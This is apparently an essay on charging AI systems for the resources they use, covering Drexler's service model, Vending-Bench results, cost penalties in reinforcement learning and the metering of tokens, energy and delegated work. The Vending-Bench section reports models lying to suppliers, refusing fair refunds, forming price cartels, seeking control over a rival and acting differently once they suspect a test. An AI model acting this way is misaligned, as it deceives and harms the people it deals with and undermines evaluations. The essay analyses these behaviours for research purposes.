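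A model pays $2 a day for its location and goes bankrupt if it misses the payment for more than ten days in a row. It also pays $100 per million output tokens, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark. At that price, ten million tokens would cost $1,000, twice the starting money. Cash counts in full toward the final score but unsold goods add nothing, so a model has good reason to run down its stock near the end of the year.

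OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first on the leaderboard that Andon Labs published after testing it, with an average of $15,515, or 31 times what it started with. By mid-November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it with $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The best score has risen by roughly $822 a month. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Lack of skill probably limits the models more than the charges do.

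The Grok models show what happens as skill improves. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives an average of $35 for Grok 4.3, $3,887 for Grok 4.5 and $10,537 for Grok 4.7. With a bounded task, a more capable system can often finish using fewer resources. When the score is a bank balance, it ends up with more. (Newer models don't always do better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 made about $1,900 less than Opus 5.)

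Running the models also costs Andon Labs real money, which the simulated balance leaves out. A year with GPT-6 Astra costs $810 in fees to OpenAI, and a year with GPT-6 Sol costs $104. Astra ends the year with about $1,090 more in simulated money than Sol. If the simulated dollars were real, a firm that wanted the highest profit would choose Astra, pay the extra $706 and come out about $380 ahead, although a gap that small could easily be due to chance. A firm that wanted a vending machine run adequately at the lowest cost would choose Sol.

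Vending-Bench 2 does not test Drexler's central claim. It sets a deadline and confines the model to one vending machine, but it doesn't cap the money that counts toward the score, and the instructions are to make as much as possible. A model that accumulates cash is therefore doing what it was told to do. The benchmark is useful for seeing how models behave when only costs and income affect the score.

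### Lies and price-fixing

Some of that behaviour is dishonest. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model had, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda and had asked unsuccessfully for a lower price. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged.

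These lies are a way to save money. Charging a system for its purchases gives it a reason to buy less and bargain harder, and its score improves by the same 35 cents whether it got the discount with an honest argument or a false quote. Vending-Bench 2 does not satisfy Drexler's premise that side effects must also lower the score, because it has no penalty for deceiving a supplier.

| Model | Average balance when playing alone | Conduct that Andon Labs reports |
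|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about 30 times |

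The model with the highest balance in the table never lied, so success in this test doesn't require dishonesty. All five models had the same profit objective but behaved differently, so the objective alone doesn't determine how a model behaves. Whatever training made GPT-6 Astra honest restrained it more than anything in the score did.

The cartels appeared in Vending-Bench Arena, a version of the test in which several models run vending machines at the same location. The models can trade and cooperate, but each gets its own score. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a game in which every model was buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. The cut reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64 and gave it a chance to take its rivals' customers.

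Models have also sought power over their competitors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a rival into a wholesale customer so that it could dictate the rival's prices, which its reasoning described as "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain." In the Arena, Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate price collusion, and in the company's other internal business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Neither of the two standing charges makes this behavior more expensive. Making a rival dependent takes only a few emails, and it can bring in money for the rest of the year.

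The Arena meets several of the conditions that Drexler says make collusion among AI systems easier. It has few participants, and they resemble one another and deal with each other repeatedly. Drexler recommends using many diverse systems that each make single decisions and can't see most of what the others do. A developer can arrange this for the systems he had in mind, which answer questions and criticize each other's answers, but sellers in a market can usually see each other's prices and face the same decision every day. A price cartel is still fragile in the way he describes, because a single member can break it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for a cent.

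One reason for caution is that a model may realize it is in a simulation. According to 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench 2 and recalled from the published paper how the simulator calculates demand. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, paid 40% more for the same goods and came twelfth with $9,628. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution. A model that doubts that its suppliers are real may treat them worse than real ones, or better if it thinks someone is grading its honesty.

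Andon Labs has since tested models on running real businesses. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses of their own choosing. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and the ability to create further agents. Customers had to be able to get refunds easily, and the models could not send unsolicited sales messages.

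All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money. The average loss, calculated from the results, was $89 for GPT-6.2 Astra, $203 for Claude and $256 for Gemini. Astra came first mostly because it spent little. It sold nothing, while Claude made 11 sales. A business that did nothing would have broken even. This matches the bottom row of the growth table, where costs are at least as high as returns and the best plan is to keep the money. But 77 hours is a short time for a new business, and advertising bought in the first three days could bring in customers later.

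### Thrifty services in a growing firm

A firm can accumulate resources even if none of its AI systems has profit as an objective. Suppose the publisher uses separate services to translate books, find sources and lay out pages, and each does a bounded job at the lowest cost. None of them gains anything from extra machines. But the publisher sells the books and can spend the profit on more books and more machines to produce them.

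The more economical the services are, the faster such a firm can grow. Suppose the services of the business that makes 10% a round come to need 5% fewer inputs for the same output. Its return rises to about 15.8% a round, and after 50 rounds its $500 becomes about $763,000 instead of $58,700. Each job uses less, but the firm does so many more jobs that its total use of inputs rises enormously. In most trades demand would run out long before that, and the firm might choose to pay its owners instead of reinvesting. The arithmetic shows only that making each service more economical does not necessarily reduce the firm's total use of inputs, and can increase it.

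Drexler accepts that AI services as a whole would tend toward the same goals that Bostrom ascribes to individual agents, including self-preservation, better technology and more resources. Developers keep useful software and scrap software that causes trouble, competition improves hardware, and valuable services bring in resources. The global economy already shows all of these tendencies. Drexler calls them tropisms, a word biologists use for growth in response to a stimulus, such as a plant's growth toward light.

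He replies that a tropism is not a will. Attributing a "superintelligent will" to such a system would be like attributing a will to an ecosystem, which may be a useful view but does not make the two equivalent. He also rejects the idea that a diffuse system would turn itself into a single agent to pursue these goals better, because that argument assumes the system already has an agent's purposes.

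This answers the worry about concealment and resistance better than the worry that resources will accumulate. If no part of the economy plans to gather resources, no part has a reason to conceal such a plan or to resist a government that interferes. People can tax the firms, break them up or change the law. But the resources still accumulate, and whoever depended on them before has to do without. Market outcomes can also be bad without anybody intending them. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports findings that even simple pricing algorithms, which nobody would say have intentions, can raise prices.

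### Who asks for as much as possible

Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, objects that such a firm could stop needing people at the top. Its chief executive gets strategic advice from one AI service and has another carry out decisions. Once the executive can't improve on either service's work, the firm has no reason to keep paying one. The narrow services then consolidate into a single system that makes decisions and acts on them, and its owners may well give it an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

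The two therefore differ mainly over how likely such systems are. Drexler argues that a set of bounded jobs covers nearly everything people want, including choosing services, supplying them with resources and checking their results. Ngo doubts that the job of combining services is so easy to bound. A system that directs many others on new tasks would need a broad understanding of the world, and probably very long training episodes to learn to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use every service it directs to pursue them. Ngo expects Drexler to answer that this overseer could consist of bounded services, but thinks such an arrangement couldn't compete with a more unified system, partly because many complex tasks don't divide neatly into parts.

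Andon Labs' tests give Ngo some support. A single general-purpose model finds the suppliers, negotiates, sets prices and keeps the accounts, and the test's designers found it natural to make its goal the highest possible balance. They chose that goal because it makes a good test, so their choice is little evidence of what firms would ask for. The losses in the real-money test count against Ngo, because they suggest that in December 2026 an owner would still have been unwise to dismiss the chief executive.

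Owners might also prefer a profit objective because profit is easy to measure. Slate Star Codex reports that Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, worried that AI services will naturally be better at meeting objective criteria than at improving the world in some vaguer sense. A company can check whether a service has increased its profits or the clicks on its website, but it is much harder to check whether the company has acted responsibly or given the website's visitors anything of value. AI could then strengthen some of the worst tendencies in society without giving ordinary people a matching increase in power. Christiano concluded that safety researchers should try to make AI as good at the vague tasks as it will be at the measurable ones.

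Christiano's worry applies even to bounded services, without consolidation or any system with a will, because a firm can ask for this week's clicks at the lowest cost and ask again next week. Refunds in Vending-Bench 2 are a small example. A customer with a spoiled drink has a fair claim to a refund, but paying it lowers the balance, and the score doesn't include fair treatment of customers. Both Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 refused such claims. A developer could discourage this by subtracting from the score for each refusal, but would first have to decide which claims were fair.

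## Training models with costs in the reward

A developer who wants to charge a model for refusing refunds, or for anything else, usually applies the charge during training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Adding a cost changes only the score:

*R* = *S* − *λc*

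Here *S* is the task score, *c* is the amount of a resource used (tokens, tool calls or seconds), and *λ* is the charge per unit. This is the net-value objective again.

Many current methods have the model attempt each task several times and compare the attempts. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question, four of them use a search tool once, and each search subtracts *λ* = 0.1 from the score. If all eight answers are right, the attempts without a search score 1 and the others 0.9, so the model learns to search less. If only the attempts with a search are right, they score 0.9 and the others 0, so the model learns to search more. But if none of the eight attempts uses the tool, the penalty is zero for all of them and doesn't affect the comparison. A model that has stopped searching can't learn from these attempts that a search would have helped.

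The size of the charge matters too. In *MAO-ARAG*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a planner that decides how another model will answer a question, for example by rewriting it, splitting it up or searching Wikipedia. The planner's reward is the quality of the answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus a weight times the combined cost of tokens, extra rounds and searching. A search counts as one full unit, so a weight of 0.2 subtracts the equivalent of 20 points of answer quality for each search. On the two test sets compared, the answering model averaged about 41 points with no search and about 54 with a planner trained without any charge. Once the weight passed 0.2, the planner chose overly simple procedures and quality fell quickly. This is roughly what the stopping rule predicts, since the charge for a single search then exceeded the 13 points that the whole procedure gained on average.

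### Charging for the length of reasoning

Language models often write long reasoning before they answer, and developers pay for every token. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes the usual length penalty, in which a right answer receives a reward of 1 minus a small amount per token and a wrong answer receives 0.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, with a penalty of 0.005 per token on right and wrong answers alike. After 50 training steps, the average answer to a set of school mathematics problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The paper presents this as a reason not to rely on length penalties, but this penalty was too high for anyone who wanted the problems solved. At the original average length, it equalled about two-fifths of the value of a right answer. Shortening the answers reduced the penalty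 by more than the lost accuracy was worth, so the average reward rose from about 0.15 to about 0.21.

Including resource use in the reward can also improve accuracy if the model was wasting effort. *ToolSciVer* (2026) trained a model to check scientific claims against charts and other figures, with and without a reward for economical tool use. The reward raised accuracy by 4.24 and 5.14 points on two test sets. Average tool calls per example fell from 1.05 to 0.74, and average response length fell from 2,760 to 1,362 tokens. The test prompt encouraged tool use, so the model was probably wasting more effort than usual without the reward.

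Later methods try to penalize useful reasoning less. In *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026) compared their method with an existing one that already penalized length. They cut the penalty by up to 10% on steps where the model works out how to approach a problem, and raised it by 10% on steps that repeat an earlier sentence word for word. Average length fell from 7,188 tokens to 6,963, while accuracy stayed at about 62.07%. Raising the penalty on repetition alone saved only about 10 tokens. Nearly all of this small saving appeared only when the penalty on reasoning was also cut, which is surprising because one would expect a lower penalty to make answers longer.

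The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes another approach, which penalizes each token more on easy problems than on hard ones and estimates difficulty from the share of attempts that succeed. Easy problems get the larger penalty because extra reasoning usually adds little when the model was already going to answer correctly.

### When a model needs the tool it pays for

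*Translate-R1* (Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of different charges. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons well in English but poorly in languages with little text online, such as Hausa and Quechua. The model could request up to two translations per question from a much larger model. Before training, it rarely did so, even for questions it couldn't understand. When the reward included no charge for translation, it learned to request translations of nearly everything, including mathematics problems in languages it already handled well.

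The team then tried several ways of charging, all with *λ* set to 0.1:

- A flat charge subtracts 0.1 for every call, whatever the outcome.
- A method called OTC rewards the answer that uses the tool most economically among the attempts at the same question, so a right answer with no translation does best.
- A gated charge also favours right answers that use fewer calls, but only when at least six of the eight attempts at a question were right without translation.

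The table gives the score for each version of the model, followed by its tool use.

| Training | Multiple choice, low-resource languages | Mathematics, low-resource languages | Multiple choice, high-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 (1.4%) | 30.1 (7.3%) | 82.3 (0.0%) |
| Free translation | 76.0 (66.2%) | 62.8 (92.7%) | 82.3 (77.2%) |
| Flat charge | 48.7 (1.4%) | 51.5 (27.8%) | 82.0 (0.3%) |
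| OTC | 50.2 (1.5%) | 42.2 (22.8%) | 82.7 (0.0%) |
| Gated charge | 74.5 (47.5%) | 61.2 (55.6%) | 80.7 (19.7%) |

On multiple-choice questions in the low-resource languages, training with the flat charge didn't improve the model. It almost never translated, and it scored 27 points less than the model with free translation. Training missed a policy that would have done better even after the charge. Two translations cost 20 points, so the free-translation model would still have netted at least 56 if it had been charged for both on every question, which is more than the flat-charge model scored.

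The size of the charge also made little difference. Jayarao and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 0.3, and without the gate every setting ended at the same low level of tool use. If the charge had worked as a price, a sixfold change should have affected how much the model translated. Drexler's argument assumes that a system optimizes an objective that includes the charge, and here that assumption failed without any deception or reward hacking.

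One likely reason is a lack of experience with tools. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that large penalties for tool use early in training can discourage a model from trying tools at all, so it never learns when they help. The translation model started with a tool-use rate of 1.4% on these questions, so it had little chance to learn this.

Lucky guesses make this worse. Suppose a model can't read a four-option question without translating it, and it guesses in seven attempts and translates in the eighth. At least one of the seven guesses will be right 87% of the time. A method that rewards the right answer that uses the fewest resources will then favour the lucky guess over the attempt that translated the question. As the model translates less, more of its right answers come from luck.

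The gate breaks this cycle by requiring six right answers out of seven without translation before the charge applies. A model guessing with a one-in-four chance of being right would meet that requirement on only about one in 750 questions. A model that is right 90% of the time without help would meet it on about 85% of questions, so the charge still applies where translation is unnecessary. The threshold needs to be high, because when the team lowered it to four, tool use on mathematics in the low-resource languages fell from 58% to 38% at the same stage of training.

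The gated model kept the full benefit of free translation at 66% of the cost. It still translated some multiple-choice questions in languages it knew well. On those questions, the model trained with a flat charge almost never translated and scored slightly higher. A publisher that worked only in French and Chinese would have done better with the flat charge.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, found an even more complete collapse in tool use. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model with OTC on research questions that require web searches and other tools. After 300 steps, it averaged 0.01 calls per attempt. Their own method sets a reference number of calls for each task before training, based on a shortened version of a successful attempt, and charges the model relative to that number. It also adds the original successful attempt to every group of attempts being compared, so each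 group includes at least one that used tools. On GAIA, a test of research tasks, the 27-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 51.3% to 57.4% with the stronger of two charges, while its average number of calls fell from 10.66 to 5.20.

### Asking people what a step should cost

In all these experiments, the developers chose the charges. Chen and colleagues, who trained the question-answering planner, gave tokens, rounds and searches equal weight, but acknowledge that the right weights may differ. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that book car rides in Chinese. In *RideWay*, they instead used people's preferences to estimate how much an extra message to the customer should count compared with an extra tool call, such as checking a route.

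First, human annotators did each task themselves, and the median numbers of messages and calls became the reference levels. The team then showed annotators two complete transcripts in which agents had successfully done the same task, and asked which was more efficient. The annotators did not see the counts. If a transcript has *e*₁ tool calls and *e*₂ messages beyond the reference levels, its cost is

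*C* = *ae*₁ + *be*₂

The probability that someone prefers transcript *i* to transcript *j* is assumed to be

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(*C*ᵢ − *C*ⱼ))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into a scale. The team fitted *a* and *b* to 320 judgments and got 0.1235 for a tool call and 0.2448 for a message. An extra message therefore counts about twice as much as an extra call, though the data are consistent with anything from 1.4 to 3 times. The model predicts that people will prefer one extra call to five extra messages 75% of the time. A failed booking scores zero, and a successful one scores e^(−*C*), so each extra call multiplies the score by 0.88 and each extra message by 0.78.

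These estimates predicted 78.7% of preferences on new tasks. They were right 90.6% of the time when the transcripts differed in the number of messages, but only half the time when just the tool calls differed. In those cases, annotators chose the transcript with more calls as often as the one with fewer. A second annotator agreed with the first on 78% of such pairs, so the choices were not random. Annotators could apparently distinguish useless calls from ones that protected the customer's wishes, which is not possible from the number of calls alone.

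Han and colleagues built this score to evaluate agents and did not train any with it. It also measures what annoys a customer, which may have little to do with the resources a system uses. For example, an agent that rented a thousand servers in a single call would lose only 12% of its score.

### Habits of thrift

A model that makes fewer calls after training may have learned to weigh the benefit of each call against the penalty for making it, or it may have learned habits that happened to save calls on the training tasks. Testing it on different tasks shows which it learned.

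The gated translation model did well on this test, so it had learned something more general than a list of languages. In nine languages that were not in its training, it kept 94% of the benefit of free translation on multiple-choice questions and 85% on mathematics where its own ability was weak. It used the tool much less in languages it already handled well.

The research models had mixed results. Ye and colleagues tested their models on four sets of easier questions, most of which take only two steps to answer. At the setting that favored fewer calls, the 9-billion-parameter model made 23% as many calls as before training, but its success rate fell on all four sets, including a drop from 75.8% to 63.2% on one. It had learned to make fewer calls on long tasks, where many were unnecessary, and it then skipped calls it needed on short tasks. The models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters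 had no significant drop in success rate at that setting.

Users of these models can choose between two levels of effort with a tag in the prompt. Training attached a different charge to each tag and used a charge between the two for prompts with no tag. On GAIA, the trained 9-billion-parameter model averaged 3.42 calls with the low-effort tag, 4.29 with no tag and 4.44 with the high-effort tag. The untrained model averaged 7.01 calls with the low-effort tag and 7.77 with the high-effort tag, so the tags alone saved little. The experiments did not test whether the model would respond sensibly to a charge it was not trained on, as a system that really weighed costs would.

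Each of these tests used new questions but the same tools. If an agent limits its web searches, developers therefore can't infer much about how careful it will be with money or rented servers.

### Agents that can't predict their own bills

A penalty for resource use during training doesn't require the model to forecast that use, because a program can count the tokens afterwards. But a running system needs an estimate of the resources another step will use before it can decide whether the step is worthwhile.

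Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, studied how well agents make such estimates. They ran eight models from 2025 on 500 real software problems, four times each, with no charge for tokens. Most of the expense was for input tokens. Smith (2026) explains in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* that an agent rereads the original prompt and everything that has happened since before each new action, so the bill grows faster as the agent works.

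Two runs of the same agent on the same problem could differ by up to thirty times in token use, although the most expensive of four runs typically cost only about twice as much as the cheapest. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. A charge in the reward could probably remove much of this spending without losing many solutions, though some runs may have been expensive because they had already gone wrong.

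Before each task, the researchers also had the agent inspect the code and predict how many tokens it would use. The correlation between predicted and actual use was never higher than 0.39, so the predictions accounted for at most about 15% of the variation in actual use. All eight models underestimated how many tokens they would use. Predictions improved with each new version of Claude Sonnet, so models released since may do better.

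A charge for resources restrains an agent less if the agent underestimates how much it will use, even if the price is right. Suppose the publisher's agent is repairing its typesetting software, a job worth $10, and expects to finish for another $4. It spends the $4, the fault remains, and it again expects to finish for another $4. It can't recover the money already spent, so each time it seems worth paying $4 to gain $10. After five rounds, the agent has spent $20 on a repair worth $10.

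All eight models in the study failed on 100 of the problems, and they generally spent more tokens on those than on the 230 that every model solved. The increase was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models have no reliable way to recognize a task they cannot solve. A fixed token limit would end such a run without having to predict whether it would succeed.

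Better forecasts also add to the cost. Claude Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens to predict a task's cost as to do the task, whereas GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many tokens to predict the cost as to do the task. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a cheap probe can predict what a new task will cost, and that describing some tasks more carefully substantially reduces their cost.

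### Do costs remove abilities a task doesn't need?

Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute claims that charges do more than discourage waste: "Because off-task capabilities are costly, they will be excluded by cost-sensitive optimization." In 2023, Drexler acknowledged that he had envisioned specialized systems, not the general-purpose language models that now each provide many services. But in his view, a general model makes specialization easier. He pointed out that people still adapt these models to particular tasks, using further training and prompts, and that the adapted versions perform better, cost less and behave more reliably.

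In current practice, developers adapt general models to use tools economically, as with the translation and research models above. But an adapted model can keep all its other abilities. A prompt changes what a model does without removing any abilities. Ye and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, so detaching them restores the original model.

The charges in these experiments also did not directly reward removing unrelated abilities, because they applied to calls and tokens. A model translating a novel makes no calls and uses no tokens for its ability to plan a road trip, so it gets the same reward as a model without that ability. To exclude the ability, a developer would have to charge for what the model contains, for example through a charge on its size. Drexler lists model capacity among the costs that optimization should reduce.

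Some evidence suggests that a charge for model size could work. Chen and colleagues used their 7-billion-parameter planner to train one with half a billion parameters, and answer quality fell only from 54.15 to 53.92. With a charge on every parameter, a developer would choose the small planner, which presumably knows less about everything else, though Chen and colleagues didn't test its other abilities. To test Drexler's claim directly, researchers could train several translation models under different charges for size, then compare how well those of equal translation quality write software or plan a journey.

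Drexler's more careful claim, that a trained system won't perform tasks that are both costly and irrelevant, has better support. Before training, the 9-billion-parameter research model reached a limit of 20 calls in 15.6% of its attempts, often because it was repeating itself, and nearly all of those attempts failed. After training at the thriftier setting, it reached the limit in only 1.4% of attempts.

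Charging for tools may also undermine another of Drexler's suggestions. He argued that under the right pressures, a system trained with access to an efficient outside resource will not develop the same ability itself, so it has to use an identifiable resource whenever it uses that ability. A charge on tool calls gives a model a reason to do the work internally. *AdaTIR* (2026) trained a small model with a tool charge that varied with difficulty. The model's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 6.6 points while it made 44.4% fewer calls. It was evidently doing more of the work itself, possibly in reasoning text that carried no charge. A developer who wants a record of what a system is doing may therefore prefer to keep the charge on tool calls low.

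## Which resources can be metered

Every resource charge is a price multiplied by a reading from a meter, the mechanism that records how much of a resource a system has used. A developer can charge for reasoning text as well as tool calls, because a program can count the tokens. But a system may also rely on things that no program can count, such as an archivist's goodwill.

A usable meter has to meet five requirements. The publisher's source-finding system, which pays $2 per GPU-hour, illustrates them.

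1. The meter needs a unit. A GPU-hour will do, although an hour on a new chip accomplishes more than an hour on an old one.
2. Its record has to be complete. If the meter covers rented GPUs but the system can also run jobs on the office server, time on the office server is free.
3. It has to attribute use to the right system. When the source-finder and the translator share a GPU, something has to divide the hour between them.
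4. The reading has to arrive in time. A running system needs it before deciding whether to continue. In training, it can wait until the program scores the attempt.
5. The meter has to be independent of the system it measures, so that the system can lower the reading only by using less.

Errors in the meter act like errors in the price. If the meter records only a fraction *f* of the true use *r*, the system pays *pfr* and stops where

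*V*′(*r*) = *fp*

If a meter misses half the GPU-hours, the effective price halves, and the $100 search runs for about 23 hours instead of 16. If it counts every hour twice, the search stops after about 9 hours. If it records none of them (*f* = 0), the resource effectively has no price.

### From tokens to trust

The table rates common resources against the five requirements, for an agent running on machines that its developer controls.

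| Resource | Unit | Complete record | Attribution | Timing | Independence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Token | Yes | Yes | During use | Yes, if the developer counts | Well metered |
| Processor time | Second | Yes, if it includes the operating system's own work | Usually | During use | Yes | Well metered |
| Memory | Byte-second | Yes, with frequent readings | Usually | During use | Yes | Well metered |
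| Storage | Byte-day | Yes | By account | During use | Yes | Well metered |
| Paid calls and money | Call, dollar | Yes, for known accounts | By account | Before or soon after | Yes, the seller or bank has a copy | Well metered |
| Energy | Joule | Some parts of the machine go unread | Shared among jobs | Soon after | Yes | Partly metered |
| Human attention | Minute | Only what people log | Often unclear | Afterwards | The system can influence what people report | Partly metered |
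| Work passed to other systems | Varies | Only what the other system reports | If requests identify the sender | Often afterwards | Depends on the supplier | Partly metered |
| Information gained | None that tracks usefulness | Only what passes through recorded channels | Usually | Size at once, value much later | For size only | Barely metered |
| Trust and influence | None agreed | No | Disputed | Late | No | Barely metered |
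| Future options | None agreed | No | Disputed | Perhaps never | No | Barely metered |
| Harm to third parties | Dollars, for some harms | No | Disputed | Often years later | Partly, through courts and insurers | Barely metered |

Token counts are reliable when the developer runs the model. A developer who buys tokens from another company sees only that company's count, which the company can overstate without the customer knowing, according to *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025). Much of the bill may be for reasoning that the customer never sees. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) notes that a provider can also inflate the bill without inventing any tokens, by quietly instructing the model to think in as many steps as possible. *Token Inflation* (2026) tested three recent methods of auditing token counts and showed how a dishonest provider could inflate the count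 without being detected. A provider profits from a count that is too high, which wastes the customer's money but makes a system charged for tokens use fewer of them. The system itself would gain from a count that is too low.

Energy has an excellent unit, but several jobs often share it. Providers usually run many requests on one chip at the same time. *JouleShare* (2026) defines the energy of a group of requests *S* as

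*E*(*S*) = ∫ [*P*ₛ(*t*) − *P*ᵢ] d*t*

where *P*ₛ is the power the chip draws while serving the group and *P*ᵢ is the power it draws when idle. Suppose two similar requests would each use 50 joules alone but use 70 together. Charging each for what it would use alone collects 100 joules, which is 30 too many. Charging each for the 20 joules it adds to the other collects only 40. An equal split of 35 seems fair for similar requests, but real requests differ in length, and the grouping can even affect what text the model produces. *JouleShare* charges nobody for idle power, on the grounds that the chip draws it whichever requests are running. That is reasonable for one request among many, but if a chip stays on only because the publisher's system has reserved it, the idle power is part of what that system uses.

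The sensors have limits as well. NVIDIA's standard power reading is an average over one second, which is too coarse for short bursts of work, so *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses the chip's running energy counter instead. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that GPU sensors alone cannot account for the whole machine's energy use.

Human attention is harder to record. A question from the agent counts as one message whether the editor answers it in ten seconds or spends an afternoon on it. The ride-booking study by Han and colleagues suggests a price per message, but a flat price gives the agent no reason to prefer questions that are quick to answer. Work passed to other systems is hard to record for a similar reason. If the agent hires an outside research service, the agent's meter shows one paid call, however many searches and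 model calls the service makes.

For the last four resources in the table, even the unit is missing or inadequate. File size is a poor guide to usefulness, since a 16-character password may open a bank account. A meter would have recorded Claude Fable 5's plan to control a rival's supplies as a few emails. Someone could survey the rival about how dependent it felt, but the model could influence the answer. Future options, such as a login that still works after the job ends, are easy to list but hard to value because their worth depends on what the system might later do with them. Courts sometimes put a dollar figure on harm to third parties, but long after the system has finished, and people may never trace the rest of the harm to its source.

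### Reserving before and settling after

Software for running agents already meters many of the resources that are easier to measure. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a software layer between an agent and the machine that handles the agent's requests for files, tools, models and remote services. The layer records tool and model calls, bytes read from and written to files, bytes exchanged with remote services, processor time, and the running time and peak memory of programs the agent starts. These measurements are for enforcing budgets, but a resource charge could use them too.

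Suppose the publisher's agent calls a language model to compare two passages. Agent libOS first reserves one model call and the largest number of tokens the settings allow, say 50,000. If the call uses 12,000 tokens, the software records 12,000 and releases the other 38,000. If the software confirms that the request was never sent, it releases the whole reservation. If the connection fails and the software can't determine whether the provider did the work, it records the full 50,000 unless it has a better measurement. An agent therefore can't reduce its recorded use by leaving the outcome unclear.

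This method needs only a maximum for each reservation, not a good forecast. That matters because the agents Bai and colleagues tested underestimated how many tokens they would need. A maximum is less useful to an agent deciding whether a step is worth its price, because most steps will use far less.

Agents can also start other agents. If the publisher's agent starts a helper to search library catalogues, and that helper starts another to read one catalogue, Agent libOS adds the second helper's resource use to the accounts of both helpers and the original agent. The original agent's account therefore covers the whole job, even when the work is divided among helpers.

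The order of action and accounting matters most for actions outside the machine. Suppose the agent emails an archive and the software then crashes before recording the resources used. A database can cancel its unfinished entries, but it can't recall the email. Agent libOS normally records an action's outcome first and settles the resources afterwards, so a failure in the accounting leaves an open reservation for the software to resolve when it restarts. A developer who wants a charge to influence an irreversible action therefore has to apply the charge, or at least reserve for it, before the action happens.

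Zhang cautions that the counts do not equal the provider's bill and that one counted call can involve several attempts. In the main tests with a real model, 189 calls took 195 attempts. The provider gave no figure for tokens written to a cache, so Zhang lists that total as unreported instead of zero. If a charge treated the missing figure as zero, the resource would be free. Coverage also has a large gap, because an agent with permission to run ordinary programs on the machine can use them to act outside the layer, where Agent libOS doesn't track what they do.

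### Markets inside a computer

The idea of reserving enough for the worst case dates back to at least 1988, when Drexler and the computer scientist Mark Miller proposed a version of it in a pair of papers on programs that buy processor time and memory in a market. *Markets and Computation* explains the problem with a common type of scheduler that gives every running process an equal turn on the processor. Even when the scheduler works as designed, a program can increase its share of the time by starting more processes, and it can start any number of them. If four programs run one process each, each gets 25% of the time. If one of them starts six more processes, it gets 70% and the others get 10% each. Miller and Drexler describe the processor under such a scheduler as a commons, like a shared pasture that herders ruin because none of them pays for grazing.

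*Incentive Engineering*, the companion paper, proposes to auction each slice of processor time. An ordinary auction would fail because a program needs the processor to raise its bid, so one that bids too little could never bid more. Drexler and Miller solve this by having waiting bids rise automatically. The highest bidder gets the slice and pays the second-highest bid, which gives it a reason to bid what the time is worth to it. As soon as a bid arrives, the auctioneer withdraws enough money to cover the worst-case cost of handling it. A program can start six more processes, but it has to pay for their time.

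Owners of storage charge rent to the programs that occupy it, and those programs pass the rent on to whatever uses them. A program that can't pay loses its space. Rent also removes abandoned programs on different companies' machines that keep each other in memory by referring to one another in a loop. No company can see that the whole loop is useless, but it earns nothing, so its programs eventually run out of money and lose their space.

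Drexler and Miller insist that programs must pay for everything they use, because otherwise an evolving system would foster parasites. If every program pays and passes on its costs, the final user pays for all the work done on their behalf, including work by suppliers they have never heard of. Money can then be used to meter delegated work. This fails wherever a supplier works for nothing or below cost, as many online services do for new customers.

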